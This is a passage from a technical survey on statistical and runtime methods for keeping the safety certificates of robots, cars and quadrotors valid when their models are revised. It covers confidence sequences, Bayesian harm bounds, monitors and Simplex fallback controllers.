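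Hoeffding's interval has the same width whatever the success rate, so it is wider than necessary for rare events. If 5 of 1,000 attempts cause a fault, the interval for the fault probability runs from 0 to 4.8%. Schnitzer and colleagues use a Wilson score interval, which adapts to the observed rate and runs from about 0.2% to 1.2% for the same data. The Wilson interval relies on a normal approximation, so its stated error probability is less exact.

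### Repeating the test

The 5% error probability applies to one interval, calculated after a number of attempts that the operator fixed in advance. An operator who calculates a new interval after every batch has many chances to be wrong. If each of 100 intervals used only its own fresh data and had a 5% chance of missing the true value, the chance of at least one miss would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Intervals that use all the data so far share much of their data, so the chance of at least one miss grows more slowly. With ordinary normal intervals, calculating the interval at ten equally spaced points as data accumulate raises that chance from 5% to about 19%.

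This can cause errors in both directions. An operator who stops the robot whenever an interval falls below 0.85 will eventually stop a good robot. An operator who keeps collecting data until an interval lies above 0.85, and then approves the robot, will sometimes approve a bad one.

In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) report that most earlier methods in their field use the full error probability in every round of testing, which invalidates their proofs of correctness. In each round, these methods collect data, calculate intervals for the transition probabilities and verify the resulting model. They start another round if the answer is too imprecise. For intervals that shrink in proportion to 1/√N, Kueffner and colleagues show that some stopping rules are certain to produce a wrong final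 interval. Such a rule waits until the estimate is far enough from the true value that the interval excludes it, which always happens eventually if data are unlimited.

The simplest correction is to divide the error probability among the rechecks. For 100 rechecks, each interval gets 0.05/100 = 0.0005, which increases the half-width from 0.043 to 0.064 with 1,000 attempts. If the number of rechecks has no limit, the operator can give the first recheck half of the 5%, the second a quarter, and so on. The later intervals then become very wide, with a half-width of 0.19 at the 100th recheck for 1,000 attempts.

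A model with many transitions needs the same correction. In an *interval Markov decision process*, a decision model with random transitions, each transition probability is known only to lie in an interval. The certificate depends on every interval containing the true probability, so Schnitzer and colleagues divide the permitted error probability by the number of unknown transitions. With 100 transitions, 1,000 samples for each and a single recheck, the half-width is again 0.064. With 100 rechecks, it rises to 0.080.

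The formula printed in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* divides the width of the interval by the number of transitions. For 100 transitions, this would reduce the half-width from 0.043 to 0.00043, so the intervals would become narrower as the number of intervals that could be wrong increased. Anyone who implements the method should divide the error probability instead.

### Confidence sequences

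Dividing the error probability makes the intervals wider than necessary because successive rechecks share most of their data. If one interval misses the true value, the next one probably does too, but the correction counts these as separate errors. A *confidence sequence* avoids this problem. It is a series of intervals, one after each observation, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that it differs from ordinary intervals because "for all t" is inside the probability statement. The operator can therefore look at the data after every attempt and stop for any reason.

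A betting argument shows how an operator can keep testing as data arrive and still limit false alarms. Suppose a gambler doubts that the robot's success probability is at least 0.85 and bets that it is 0.75. Each success multiplies the gambler's money by 0.75/0.85, or about 0.88, and each failure multiplies it by 0.25/0.15, or about 1.67. If the true probability is 0.85, these factors average exactly 1, and if it is higher, they average less than 1. So when the certificate's assumption is true, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of the money ever reaching 20 times the initial stake is at most 1 in 20. If the operator triggers a recheck when the money reaches that level, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% however long the test runs. To get an interval, the operator runs such bets against every possible value of the probability and keeps the values for which the money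 has never reached 20 times the stake.

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, derive several sequences from related arguments. For observations between 0 and 1, their simplest formula gives a half-width of

0.85 √((ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α))/t)

after t observations, where α is the permitted error probability. (The 0.85 here is a constant, unrelated to the robot.) With 1,000 attempts and α = 0.05, this is 0.065. That is almost the same as dividing the error over 100 rechecks, but it allows unlimited rechecks.

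| Method (1,000 attempts, 5% error) | Half-width | Rechecks allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's interval | 0.043 | 1 |
| Hoeffding's interval, error divided equally | 0.064 | 100 |
| Confidence sequence | 0.065 | unlimited |

The drawback is that the robot needs about 2,300 attempts to reach the precision that a single planned test reaches with 1,000. Howard and colleagues recommend their simple formula only when simplicity is essential. One of their tighter sequences stays at most twice as wide as an ordinary normal interval as the sample grows 100,000-fold.

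Kueffner and colleagues built a tool that applies confidence sequences to decision models. On their benchmarks, it needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art. The confidence sequences account for only part of this reduction, because the tool also uses a new statistical test and a more efficient way to combine sampling with verification.

The method assumes that the engineer knows which transitions are possible. Without that knowledge, or a lower limit on the probability of any possible transition, no finite amount of data can rule out a very rare transition that leads to disaster. If the robot does something that the model treats as impossible, the operator can conclude that the model is wrong without a statistical test.

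### Intervals that follow a changing environment

When a probability changes over time, a confidence sequence for the average can be misleading. Suppose a robot makes 10,000 attempts with a success rate of 90%, then a part wears out and the rate drops to 70%. After 500 more attempts, the overall success rate is still 89%, and the confidence sequence gives an interval of about 87% to 91%. That interval is correct for the average so far, but the robot's current success rate is well outside the certified range.

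*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* introduced a more adaptable method for learning decision models, *linearly updating intervals*. The statistical rule behind it comes from work by Gero Walter and Thomas Augustin in 2009. The engineer starts with an interval from L to U and a strength n, which is the number of observations that the starting interval counts for. After k hits in N trials, the new limits are

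(nL + k)/(n + N) and (nU + k)/(n + N).

For example, suppose the starting interval is 0.1 to 0.5 with a strength of 10, and 70 of 100 trials are hits. The new interval runs from (1 + 70)/110 to (5 + 70)/110, or about 0.65 to 0.68, which is entirely outside the old one. The full method uses two strengths and gives the old interval less weight when the data contradict it.

The strength normally increases by N after each update, so after a long run new data barely move the interval. If the environment may change, the engineer can cap the strength. Suppose the interval is 0.69 to 0.71 and the true probability falls to 0.2. With a strength of 10,000, 20 hits in the next 100 trials move the interval only to about 0.685 to 0.705. With the strength capped at 50, the same data move it to about 0.363 to 0.370, and a second such batch moves it to about 0.25.

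The paper compares linearly updating intervals with Hoeffding intervals, point estimates and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called UCRL2. The six test problems included simplified aircraft collision avoidance, a slippery grid with traps and two betting games. In every problem, linearly updating intervals led to an optimal policy sooner than the other methods. In another test, an agent had to move along a chain of 30 states, and the experimenters swapped the transition probabilities partway through. Only the linearly updating intervals led to optimal policies both before and after the swap, and a lower cap made them adapt faster. This test left out Hoeffding intervals because their guarantee is meaningless once the probabilities change.

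Linearly updating intervals are not guaranteed to contain the true value. In the example with 70 hits in 100 trials, the interval of 0.65 to 0.68 doesn't contain the observed rate of 0.7. It is 0.036 wide, while Hoeffding's interval for 100 trials is 0.27 wide. After the sudden change, the interval of 0.363 to 0.370 contains neither the old probability nor the new one. The policies in the experiments were usually conservative, but this is an empirical result about six problems.

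Later work by Schnitzer and colleagues allows interval learners without guarantees for building a policy, because these need less data, and then certifies the policy using guaranteed intervals learned from separate data. An operator could sensibly do something similar by using linearly updating intervals as an early warning. A shift outside the certified range would be a good reason to recheck the certificate, but an interval inside the range would not show that the certificate still applies.

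### Bayesian bounds on the risk of harm

Some model revisions can't be expressed as new intervals for separate probabilities. A Bayesian learner instead considers complete models, giving each a starting probability, or prior, and updating it to a posterior probability as data arrive. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) calls each candidate model a theory and derives limits on the risk of harm that hold throughout this process.

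Averaging over the theories can understate the risk. Suppose a driver plans a manoeuvre, and three theories about the brakes give different risks:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Strong brakes | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| Normal brakes | 0.08 | 1% |
| Worn brakes | 0.02 | 60% |

The average risk is about 1.4%, but if the brakes are worn, the true risk is 60%. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the highest risk among all theories that remain plausible. To find these, they rank the theories from most to least probable and keep each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it.

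The guarantee requires α to be below δ times the prior of the true theory, where δ is the permitted error probability. If three theories start out equally likely and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.0167. With α = 0.016, the theory that the brakes are worn is still plausible at a posterior of 0.02, and the bound is 60%. If more data reduce that posterior to 0.01, the method drops the theory and the bound falls to 1%.

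The proof uses the same reasoning as the betting argument. If the true theory generates the data, the inverse of its posterior doesn't increase on average. The chance that this inverse ever reaches 20 times its starting value is therefore at most 5%. So with at least 95% probability, the true theory's posterior always stays above a twentieth of its prior, which is enough to keep it on the plausible list. This guarantee holds at all times and for every action the system considers, so the operator doesn't have to divide the 5% error probability among rechecks.

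In the Bayesian approach, a theory can describe a changing world, such as one where brakes wear by a certain amount each week. This is an advantage over a confidence sequence for an average. To recheck a certificate, the operator can test whether it covers every plausible theory. This is the inclusion rule, with the list of plausible theories as the revised set of models.

The main weakness is that the true theory must have a prior above zero. If nobody included a loose brake line among the theories, no amount of data will add it, and the bound doesn't apply. Giving small priors to many theories helps, but makes the method more cautious. If a million theories start out equally likely, α must be below 0.00000005 for a 5% error probability. The system would then have to keep considering theories that the data make very improbable.

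Bengio and colleagues tested this in a small simulation in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions. A reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion and ended the episode. There were 1,024 possible reward rules, and a guardrail blocked actions whose estimated risk was too high. The guardrail rarely blocked anything when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. As α approached 0, explosions became rare, but the guardrail blocked almost every action and the agent earned little. Intermediate values performed about as well as averaging over the rules. However, each rule had a prior of 1/1,024, so a 5% error probability requires α to be below about 0.00005, and the intermediate values therefore had no useful guarantee.

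Calculating the posterior was easy with 1,024 rules. For a large learned model, engineers would have to approximate it, and Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation errors as an open problem. An agent that searches for permitted actions might find exactly the ones where the approximation understates the risk.

### False alarms and delay

A monitor that requires strong evidence before it triggers a recheck will react late to real changes. With the betting test, we can calculate this delay. Suppose again that the certificate requires a success probability of at least 0.85, and that the robot's success probability is already below this level when the test begins. The table gives the approximate average number of attempts before the alarm if the gambler bets on the correct new probability.

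| Chance of a false alarm | True probability 0.75 | True probability 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 140 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 4,600 |

Making false alarms 50 times rarer slightly more than doubles the delay. The size of the change affects the delay far more, and a drop to 0.83 takes about 22 times as long to detect as a drop to 0.75. The operator doesn't know the new probability in advance, but can split the initial stake between several bets. With half the stake on each of these two values and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the delay rises only to about 110 attempts for a drop to 0.75 and about 2,400 for a drop to 0.83.

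Small changes can also cause more failures before the alarm. At a success probability of 0.75, the robot fails about 9 more times than the certificate allows in the 90 or so attempts before the alarm. At 0.83, it fails about 40 more times in about 2,000 attempts. A test for small changes therefore needs a safety margin as well as many attempts. If the certificate covers probabilities down to 0.80, the operator can set the alarm to test whether the probability has fallen below 0.85. A drop to 0.75 then triggers the alarm after about 90 attempts, compared with about 400 if the test used 0.80. However, the alarm will occasionally prompt an unnecessary recheck when the probability is between 0.80 and 0.85.

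The delay is longer if the change comes after a long period of normal operation. Over 1,000 attempts with a success probability of 0.9, the gambler loses almost everything. If the probability then falls to 0.75, the gambler has to win back the losses first, so the alarm takes about 1,900 attempts instead of 90. The operator can avoid this extra delay by restarting the test every 1,000 attempts with a new stake. But each restart adds another 5% chance of a false alarm, so the operator has to accept up to one false alarm per 20,000 attempts on average. In general, a test that has to detect changes at any time can't also keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm low.

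Exact monitors react faster, but a ModelPlex model monitor still detects a deviation only at the next measurement, when the system may already be unsafe. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) notes that the system could have recovered from such a deviation if the fallback controller had intervened when it began. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a *prediction monitor*. Before each control step, it checks whether a deviation of up to a stated maximum size could make the system unsafe before the next step. If so, the fallback controller takes over. This works only if the real deviation stays within the stated maximum.

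Even an immediate alarm may come too late for the car with 45 m of clear road. If the brakes deliver only 4 m/s² and the car is already braking fully from 20 m/s, no controller can stop it in time. The operator has to discover the weak brakes earlier, for example by briefly testing full braking on an empty road.

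## What the system may do while its certificate is in doubt

After a model revision or a failed monitor check, the system no longer has a proof of safety, but it may keep running if another argument shows that it can avoid harm until someone rechecks or repairs the certificate. The table lists the options and what each one requires.

| Option | Requirement | Example for a car at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
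| Continue as before | Every model that the data leave open lies inside the certified range | New tests put the braking at 6 to 7 m/s² |
| Stay in a smaller region | The safety argument for that region still holds | The car slows down and obeys a lower speed limit |
| Check only the next few seconds | The check uses the revised model and finishes in time | The car simulates full braking before each action |
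| Hand over to a fallback controller | The system is still inside the fallback's safe set | Emergency braking starts while there is enough road left |
| Stop | The system can reach a state where it can safely remain | The road has a hard shoulder |

A system can combine these options. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that, as uncertainty grows, the system first tighten its operating limits, then block individual actions, and finally hand control to a simpler controller.

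Suppose a test shows that the car's brakes deliver only 4 m/s². With 45 m of clear road, capping the speed just under 19 m/s restores safety without a halt, and slows a car travelling at 20 m/s by only about 5%. But if the car is still travelling at 20 m/s when an obstacle is 45 m away, it needs 50 m to stop, so the warning has come 5 m too late.

### Staying where the old assumptions still hold

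A model that is wrong in some states may still be right in others, and a system can sometimes stay in the states where it is right. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) builds a method on this idea for robots that learn while they operate. A learned controller may take any action in the interior of a safe set, and a safety controller overrides it at the boundary.

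The equation ẋ = f(x, u, d(x)) describes the robot, where x is the state, ẋ its rate of change, u the control input and d(x) the model's error in state x. Nobody knows d(x) exactly, so the proof assumes it lies in a set D(x), such as the interval from −1.5 to 1.5 m/s².

Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest violation of a safety constraint, negative if the robot is already violating one. Suppose the controller tries to keep l high while an opponent picks model errors from D(x) to push it down. The *safety value function* V(x) is the lowest value l ever reaches from x if both play as well as possible. If V(x) is at least zero, the controller can avoid a violation forever.

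For the car, l is the clear road remaining, and under the worst permitted error the car brakes at exactly 5 m/s². V is then the barrier function from the original proof, d − v²/10, which is the distance left once the car has stopped.

Earlier methods used only the boundary where V = 0. Fisac and colleagues prove that for any α ≥ 0, the states with V ≥ α also form a safe set. The best action can always keep V from falling, because V is defined as the robot's worst future margin, and a fall despite the best action would make that margin smaller than V. A controller that takes the best action whenever V drops to α therefore keeps V at or above α.

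The proof only needs the model error to lie within D(x) in states where V equals α. The robot moves continuously, so it must pass through one of these states before V can fall below α. Suppose a drone's model is wrong within half a metre of the floor. V is never larger than the drone's distance from the floor, so every state with V = 0.6 m is at least 0.6 m up, where the model is right. The drone can therefore keep V from falling below 0.6 m while engineers revise the model.

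In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021), Herbert, Choi and colleagues describe this retreat as temporary, lasting while a computer recalculates the safe set. The recalculation took 3.4 minutes on average for a simulated quadcopter with ten state variables. They consider the smaller region overly conservative, so it is worth leaving as soon as the new safe set is ready.

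Worn brakes are a harder case because they make the model wrong at every speed. The old bound fails on the boundary however large α is, so the car needs a speed limit based on the revised bound. Extra margin still helps. For example, a car at 20 m/s with V = 10 m has 50 m of clear road, just enough to stop with brakes of 4 m/s².

### When to distrust the model

The robot needs to detect when D(x) may be wrong. Fisac and colleagues estimate the model error with a *Gaussian process*, which uses noisy measurements of a function to give a normal distribution for its value at each point. In the flights where the robot learned the bound, D(x) was the range that contained the error with 95% probability. New measurements change these probabilities immediately, but recalculating V can take seconds or minutes. In the meantime, the robot tests whether the old D(x) is still credible.

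The global test uses the probability that at least one level between 0 and V(x) is sound, meaning that the model error lies within D everywhere on that level. If the robot hands control to the safety controller when this probability falls to a threshold γ₀, it stays safe for all time with probability at least γ₀. The calculation is difficult because it involves infinitely many states at once. Fisac and colleagues suggest sampling each level, but the numerical methods they cite can handle only about 25 points efficiently.

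The local test requires only λ(x), the probability that the error lies within D(x) in the current state. For example, suppose the old data gave an estimated error of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², so D runs from −0.98 to 0.98. If new data move the estimate to 0.6 and reduce the standard deviation to 0.4, λ is about 83%. If the estimate moves to 0.9 instead, λ is about 58%. With a threshold λ₀ of 80%, the safety controller would take over only in the second case.

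The switching rule is:

- If V(x) > 0 and λ(x) > λ₀, use the learned controller.
- Otherwise, use the safety controller.

The global version replaces λ with the global probability and λ₀ with γ₀. In both versions, the safety controller chooses the action that raises V fastest assuming the worst permitted error, which moves the robot away from danger. Once confidence recovers, the learned controller takes over again.

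The local test is fast enough for a small robot but gives a much weaker guarantee. It shows only that the safety controller can keep V from falling at this moment, with a probability of at least λ. It doesn't cover what happens a second later, when the robot is in a different state. Setting the threshold λ₀ close to 95% makes the safety controller intervene after minor deviations, while a low threshold lets the robot go further into states where the model may be wrong.

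### Three flights with a learning quadrotor

Fisac and colleagues tested the method on quadrotors, small helicopters with four rotors, that learned to follow a changing target height indoors. The floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m were the safety constraints.

In the first flight, the learned controller began with all its parameters at zero, so the quadrotor immediately went into free fall. The safety controller applied full thrust near the floor and prevented a crash. For a while, control switched rapidly between the two controllers at the edge of the safe set, which slowed learning because it produced little data on the effects of the learned controller's commands. After about a minute, the quadrotor roughly followed the target. The confidence tests were off, so this flight shows only that the safety controller worked while its model was adequate.

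The second flight tested model revision. The quadrotor started with a cautious error bound of ±1.5 m/s² and collected data for 10 seconds. The computer then took about 2 seconds to calculate a new bound and safe set. These were worse than the originals because the revision used too little data and made the safe set too large. When the quadrotor measured errors close to the edge of the new bound, confidence in the bound dropped and the safety controller kept the quadrotor away from the floor. A further revision, based on 20 seconds of data, produced a safe set between the first two in size. After that, low confidence caused no more interventions.

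In the third flight, the experimenters switched on a fan after about 45 seconds. It stood on the floor and pointed slightly upwards, so it disturbed the quadrotor more at lower heights. The safety calculation allowed for errors of up to 2 m/s² but not for a fan. They flew the same test with and without the local confidence test:

| | With the confidence test | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the fan | The safety controller took over near the floor | The quadrotor kept following its target height |
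| Result | It avoided the disturbed region | It hit the floor repeatedly |

Both versions had the same safety controller, so the difference came from when it intervened. Without the confidence test, it intervened only when the quadrotor reached the boundary of the safe set, which was no longer safe. With the test, it intervened while the quadrotor was still in air that the model described well.

This is good evidence for retreating early, but it comes from a single comparison. The model had only two state variables, height and vertical speed, and a motion-capture system supplied accurate measurements. The disturbance also grew gradually as the quadrotor descended, which gave some warning. A sudden gust strong enough to overpower the rotors would have left no time to retreat.

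### Checking only the next few seconds

A system can also avoid relying on a safe set calculated in advance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a procedure that runs before every action:

1. Predict the next state if the system takes the proposed action.
2. Simulate the fallback controller from that state.
3. Accept the action only if the simulated path breaks no constraint and ends in a state where the system can safely remain.
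4. Otherwise, use the fallback controller now.

Suppose the car is at 20 m/s with 53 m of clear road, its brakes slow it at 4 m/s², and it repeats this check every tenth of a second. Driving on for one step would leave 51 m, which is enough to stop, so it may continue. Another step would leave 49 m, which isn't enough, so it brakes with 51 m left.

This approach suits model revision because engineers only have to change the simulation's parameters instead of recalculating the whole safe set. But long simulations are more sensitive to noise and model errors, and when the model is uncertain, the system has to cover every path that the revised model allows. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) does something similar for racing vehicles by calculating all the positions that a vehicle could reach within a short time. It assumes that the opposing vehicle will keep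 its speed and direction, which is reasonable only for a short time.

The procedure can even remove the need to verify the fallback in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves safety for systems whose main and backup controllers are both unverified, provided that their actions pass runtime checks. If the backup controller fails to find a new safe plan, the system can follow the last plan that passed. After a model revision, however, that plan has passed only under the old model, so the system should recheck it under the new one before relying on it.

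### Checking a neural certificate as the system moves

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) applies the same idea to neural-network barrier functions. Training can produce a function that looks like a barrier but fails in some states. Verifying it everywhere is slow, and most of that work concerns states the system will never visit. The paper's monitor verifies the certificate only for states the system could reach soon.

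At each step, the monitor calculates a cone containing every state that the system could reach within the lookahead time. This calculation uses the limits of the control inputs but doesn't require information about how the controller chooses them. If the cone contains no unsafe state, the system carries on. Otherwise, the monitor looks for the certificate's boundary between the current state and the unsafe one, and tests whether the system could cross it.

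The test is fast because each neuron in the network outputs either zero or a linear function of its inputs. The network therefore divides the states into regions, and within each one it is linear and the barrier conditions become linear inequalities. The monitor checks one region on the boundary, then works outwards through neighbouring regions that overlap the cone. If any region fails, the system switches to a fail-safe mode.

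Henzinger and colleagues also show that if observations arrive every ε seconds and the fail-safe needs h seconds to work, the monitor must verify the next h + 2ε seconds in less than ε seconds. The extra 2ε allows one ε for the calculation and one for the wait until the next result. For example, a car braking at 4 m/s² takes 5 seconds to stop from 20 m/s, so with ε = 0.1 its monitor would have to verify the next 5.2 seconds in less than 0.1 seconds.

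Their test case is a simulated satellite that approaches another one and must stay within a permitted region. The simulation has six state variables and a control interval of 0.1 seconds. They trained neural network certificates of different sizes and compared the monitor with a tool that verifies the whole state space. The tool took 50 seconds for the smallest network and 253 seconds for one with twice as many layers. For a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, it returned no result within two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead.

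Full verification had found a 16-layer network to be invalid. For this network, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A flawed certificate can therefore be good enough for the next few seconds. Some of the extra warnings at 20 seconds may be false alarms, because the cone includes states that the controller would never steer towards.

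The timing guarantee requires every calculation to finish within ε, but the reported times are averages. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that calculations may take longer near the certificate's boundary, where a delay is most dangerous. They also warn that the fail-safe may not react in time if the system is already close to leaving the safe set.

After a model revision, the monitor has to use the revised model. If the car's monitor still assumed the brakes could deliver at least 5 m/s² of deceleration, its barrier function would pass every check, however weak the brakes were.

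### Handing over or stopping

The *Simplex architecture* combines a complex main controller, a simple verified fallback and a module that switches between them. *GURU* (2026) credits it to a 2001 paper by Sha. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purposes were to test new controllers safely and to update running control systems.

The fallback doesn't have to do the main controller's job. Zheng and colleagues give emergency braking, hovering and driving at restricted speed as examples. Engineers can verify such a simple controller even when the main one is a large neural network. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat this verification when the main controller changes. But that doesn't apply when the world model changes, because the proofs for the fallback and the switching rule both depend on it.

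Stopping is the simplest fallback, but it only works if the system can safely stay where it stops. A car can usually stop at the side of the road, but not on a railway crossing. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest flying in circles that are known to be clear. For a spacecraft near another one, they suggest an orbit that keeps a safe distance without using the engines. This is particularly useful when the doubt is about the thrusters, because once the spacecraft is in that orbit, its safety no longer depends on how much thrust they deliver.

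### How a fallback can fail

The most serious failure occurs when the fallback's safety proof relies on the same wrong assumption as the main certificate. Suppose emergency braking takes over when a car at 20 m/s has 40 m of clear road left, because its designers also assumed the brakes could deliver at least 5 m/s². If they deliver only 4 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s. A fallback proved safe for braking of 3 m/s² would take over with 67 m left and stop in time. The fallback should therefore be proved safe for a wider range of models than the main policy.

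Designing the fallback differently from the main system protects against some shared faults. GURU cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern is a software fault that affects every identical copy. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) argues that different algorithms or sensors make shared failures less likely. In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues note the same danger in learned systems whose components share data or internal representations. For example, if the perception system misses a pedestrian, a fallback that uses the same description of the scene won't brake either. Different software doesn't protect against faults in shared hardware, such as worn brakes.

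*SL1-Simplex* (2020), designed for self-driving vehicles on roads where the original vehicle model may be wrong, lets the fallback adapt. When the vehicle deviates too far from what the model allows, the fallback learns a new model within a limited time and uses that instead. This makes the fallback more useful in unexpected conditions, but it also makes the fallback depend on a model learned from very recent data. The quadrotor's second flight showed that such a model can be too optimistic.

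Another failure is to switch to the fallback when the system is already outside the fallback's safe set. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) states that the guarantee holds only if the system starts inside that set. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall, which hasn't hit anything yet, though no controller can prevent the crash.

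A model revision can put a system outside its safe set without any change in the system's state. A car travelling at 20 m/s with 45 m of clear road is inside the safe set if its brakes can deliver 5 m/s², but outside it if they can deliver only 4 m/s². With the weaker brakes it can't avoid the collision, but it should still brake fully to make the impact less severe. The only reliable protection is to keep some distance inside the boundary before the revision arrives.

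Repeated switching also causes problems, as the first quadrotor flight showed. Hobbs and colleagues warn that it can wear out actuators and interrupt other components. One remedy is to use different thresholds for taking over and handing back control. For example, the car's fallback could take over when V falls to 2 m and hand back control only when V reaches 7 m. Another remedy is to correct actions gradually, using a filter based on a barrier function. The filter can choose the safe action closest to the proposed one, so the system doesn't jump between two controllers.

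The original Simplex approach never returns control to the main controller, which avoids repeated switching, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. Their version can switch back, and it retrains the main controller after that controller proposes an unsafe action. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows a return once the system is safe and stable. That condition isn't enough when the model is in doubt, because a car with weakened brakes can meet it by stopping, and its brakes will still be weak. The main controller should regain full control only after a recheck has passed, or under limits that are safe for the revised model.

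Operators can also mistakenly keep the old model in force because only it has a proof. Fisac and colleagues criticise an earlier method that learned a better model to improve performance but enforced safety using the original one. They note that this restricts the system at best, and at worst fails to keep it safe. If tests show that a car brakes at 4 m/s², a proof that assumes 5 m/s² does not justify driving at 20 m/s with 45 m of clear road, because the car needs 50 m to stop.

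A cautious operator can tighten limits as soon as new data suggest more danger, but wait for a recheck before relaxing them. If the data suggest weaker brakes, the car should slow down immediately. If they suggest stronger brakes, it should keep to the old limit until a recheck supports a higher one. This would have avoided the problem in the quadrotor's second flight, where a hasty revision enlarged the safe set. The rule is easy to apply to brakes because weaker brakes are always worse. It doesn't work when errors in both directions are dangerous, as in the earlier feedback example where no single gain suited every value of *a*.

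Even a cautious response can cause harm if the evidence behind it is wrong. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which Hobbs and colleagues describe, takes over from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness. But its designers ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions, and the system is not allowed to act if a subsystem it depends on has failed. With a faulty navigation sensor, it might otherwise roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

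### How much time is left

All these options depend on acting early enough. Let T_left be the time for which the main policy can continue before the system leaves the fallback's safe set, calculated with the revised model. If the system switches before anyone rechecks the certificate, it needs

T_detect + T_switch < T_left.

T_detect is the time it takes to notice the problem, and T_switch is the time before the fallback takes effect. If the system waits for the result of a recheck before switching, it needs

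T_detect + T_recheck + T_switch < T_left.

A car travelling at constant speed v, with d metres of clear road ahead and a braking deceleration of b, must start braking within T_left = (d − v²/(2b))/v to stop before the clear road ends. The table shows T_left for v = 20 m/s and b = 4 m/s².

| Clear road | Time until the car reaches the obstacle | T_left |
|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 2.25 s | none |
| 60 m | 3.0 s | 0.5 s |
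| 90 m | 4.5 s | 2.0 s |
| 150 m | 7.5 s | 5.0 s |

T_left is always 2.5 seconds shorter than the time to the obstacle, because the car needs room to brake. If the car takes 0.2 seconds to detect the problem and 0.1 seconds to apply the brakes, 60 m of clear road is enough when it brakes before rechecking, but it needs 96 m if it waits for a 2-second recheck first.

The calculation should allow for the worst action the main policy could take in the meantime. If the car with 60 m of clear road might accelerate at 2 m/s², T_left falls from 0.5 to about 0.33 seconds. Slowing down increases T_left. At 14 m/s, the same 60 m gives the car about 2.5 seconds, enough to wait for the 2-second recheck and still brake in time.

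The model may also stop being reliable before T_left runs out. Fisac and colleagues derive a lower limit on how long it remains reliable by dividing the distance between the current model error and the edge of its bound by the fastest rate at which that distance can shrink. Suppose a drone's model error is 0.5 m/s² from the edge of a constant bound and can change by at most 1 m/s² per metre of height. If the drone climbs or descends at no more than 2 m/s, the model remains reliable for at least 0.25 seconds.

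A statistical alarm that needs 90 attempts is too slow for an emergency, but it can still prompt an operator to lower the speed limit in advance. The F-16 system shows how short the time for an emergency response can be. Its designers measure how long a recovery can be delayed before the aircraft would scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from this that a takeover with less than 1.5 seconds left would not annoy pilots. If a revised model shows that the aircraft pulls up more slowly than expected, a takeover planned with 1.5 seconds left actually has less time than that.

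Once the fallback has taken over, the time limit depends on how long the fallback can keep the system safe. A parked car can wait for days, but a circling aeroplane has to land before its fuel runs out. With 40 minutes of fuel to spare, the aeroplane can wait for a recalculation that takes 3 minutes, but probably not for an engineer to find a new proof by hand.

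## Checking whether the old certificate holds for the revised model

A certificate may still hold when a revised model falls outside its certified range, so the next step is to recheck it. Some rechecks only compare two recorded numbers, while others rerun a proof of more than a million lines. An operator should start with the recheck that needs the least computation and try one that needs more only if the first fails.

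### Why checking is usually cheaper than finding

Consider again the robot that repeats a task until an attempt succeeds, with probability p, or causes a fault, with probability q. To find its fault probability F, an engineer has to solve F = q + (1 − p − q)F. To check that F is at most some number x, it is enough to confirm that

q + (1 − p − q)x ≤ x.

Suppose the certificate gives x = 0.01 for a robot with p = 0.95 and q = 0.005. The left side is 0.00545, which is below 0.01, so the bound holds. If a revision raises q to 0.009, the left side becomes 0.00941 and the bound still holds. If the revised values are p = 0.94 and q = 0.012, the left side is 0.01248 and the check fails.

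Solving for one unknown is as easy as checking it. In a model with many states, however, the fault probabilities depend on each other, so finding them can take many passes through the model, while checking them takes one. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, store a bound for each state and compare it with the bounds of the states that can follow. They proved their checker correct in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. The checker takes a few seconds for about 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for a million. Checking still roughly doubled the total running time in their tests, and reading the input files was a major bottleneck.

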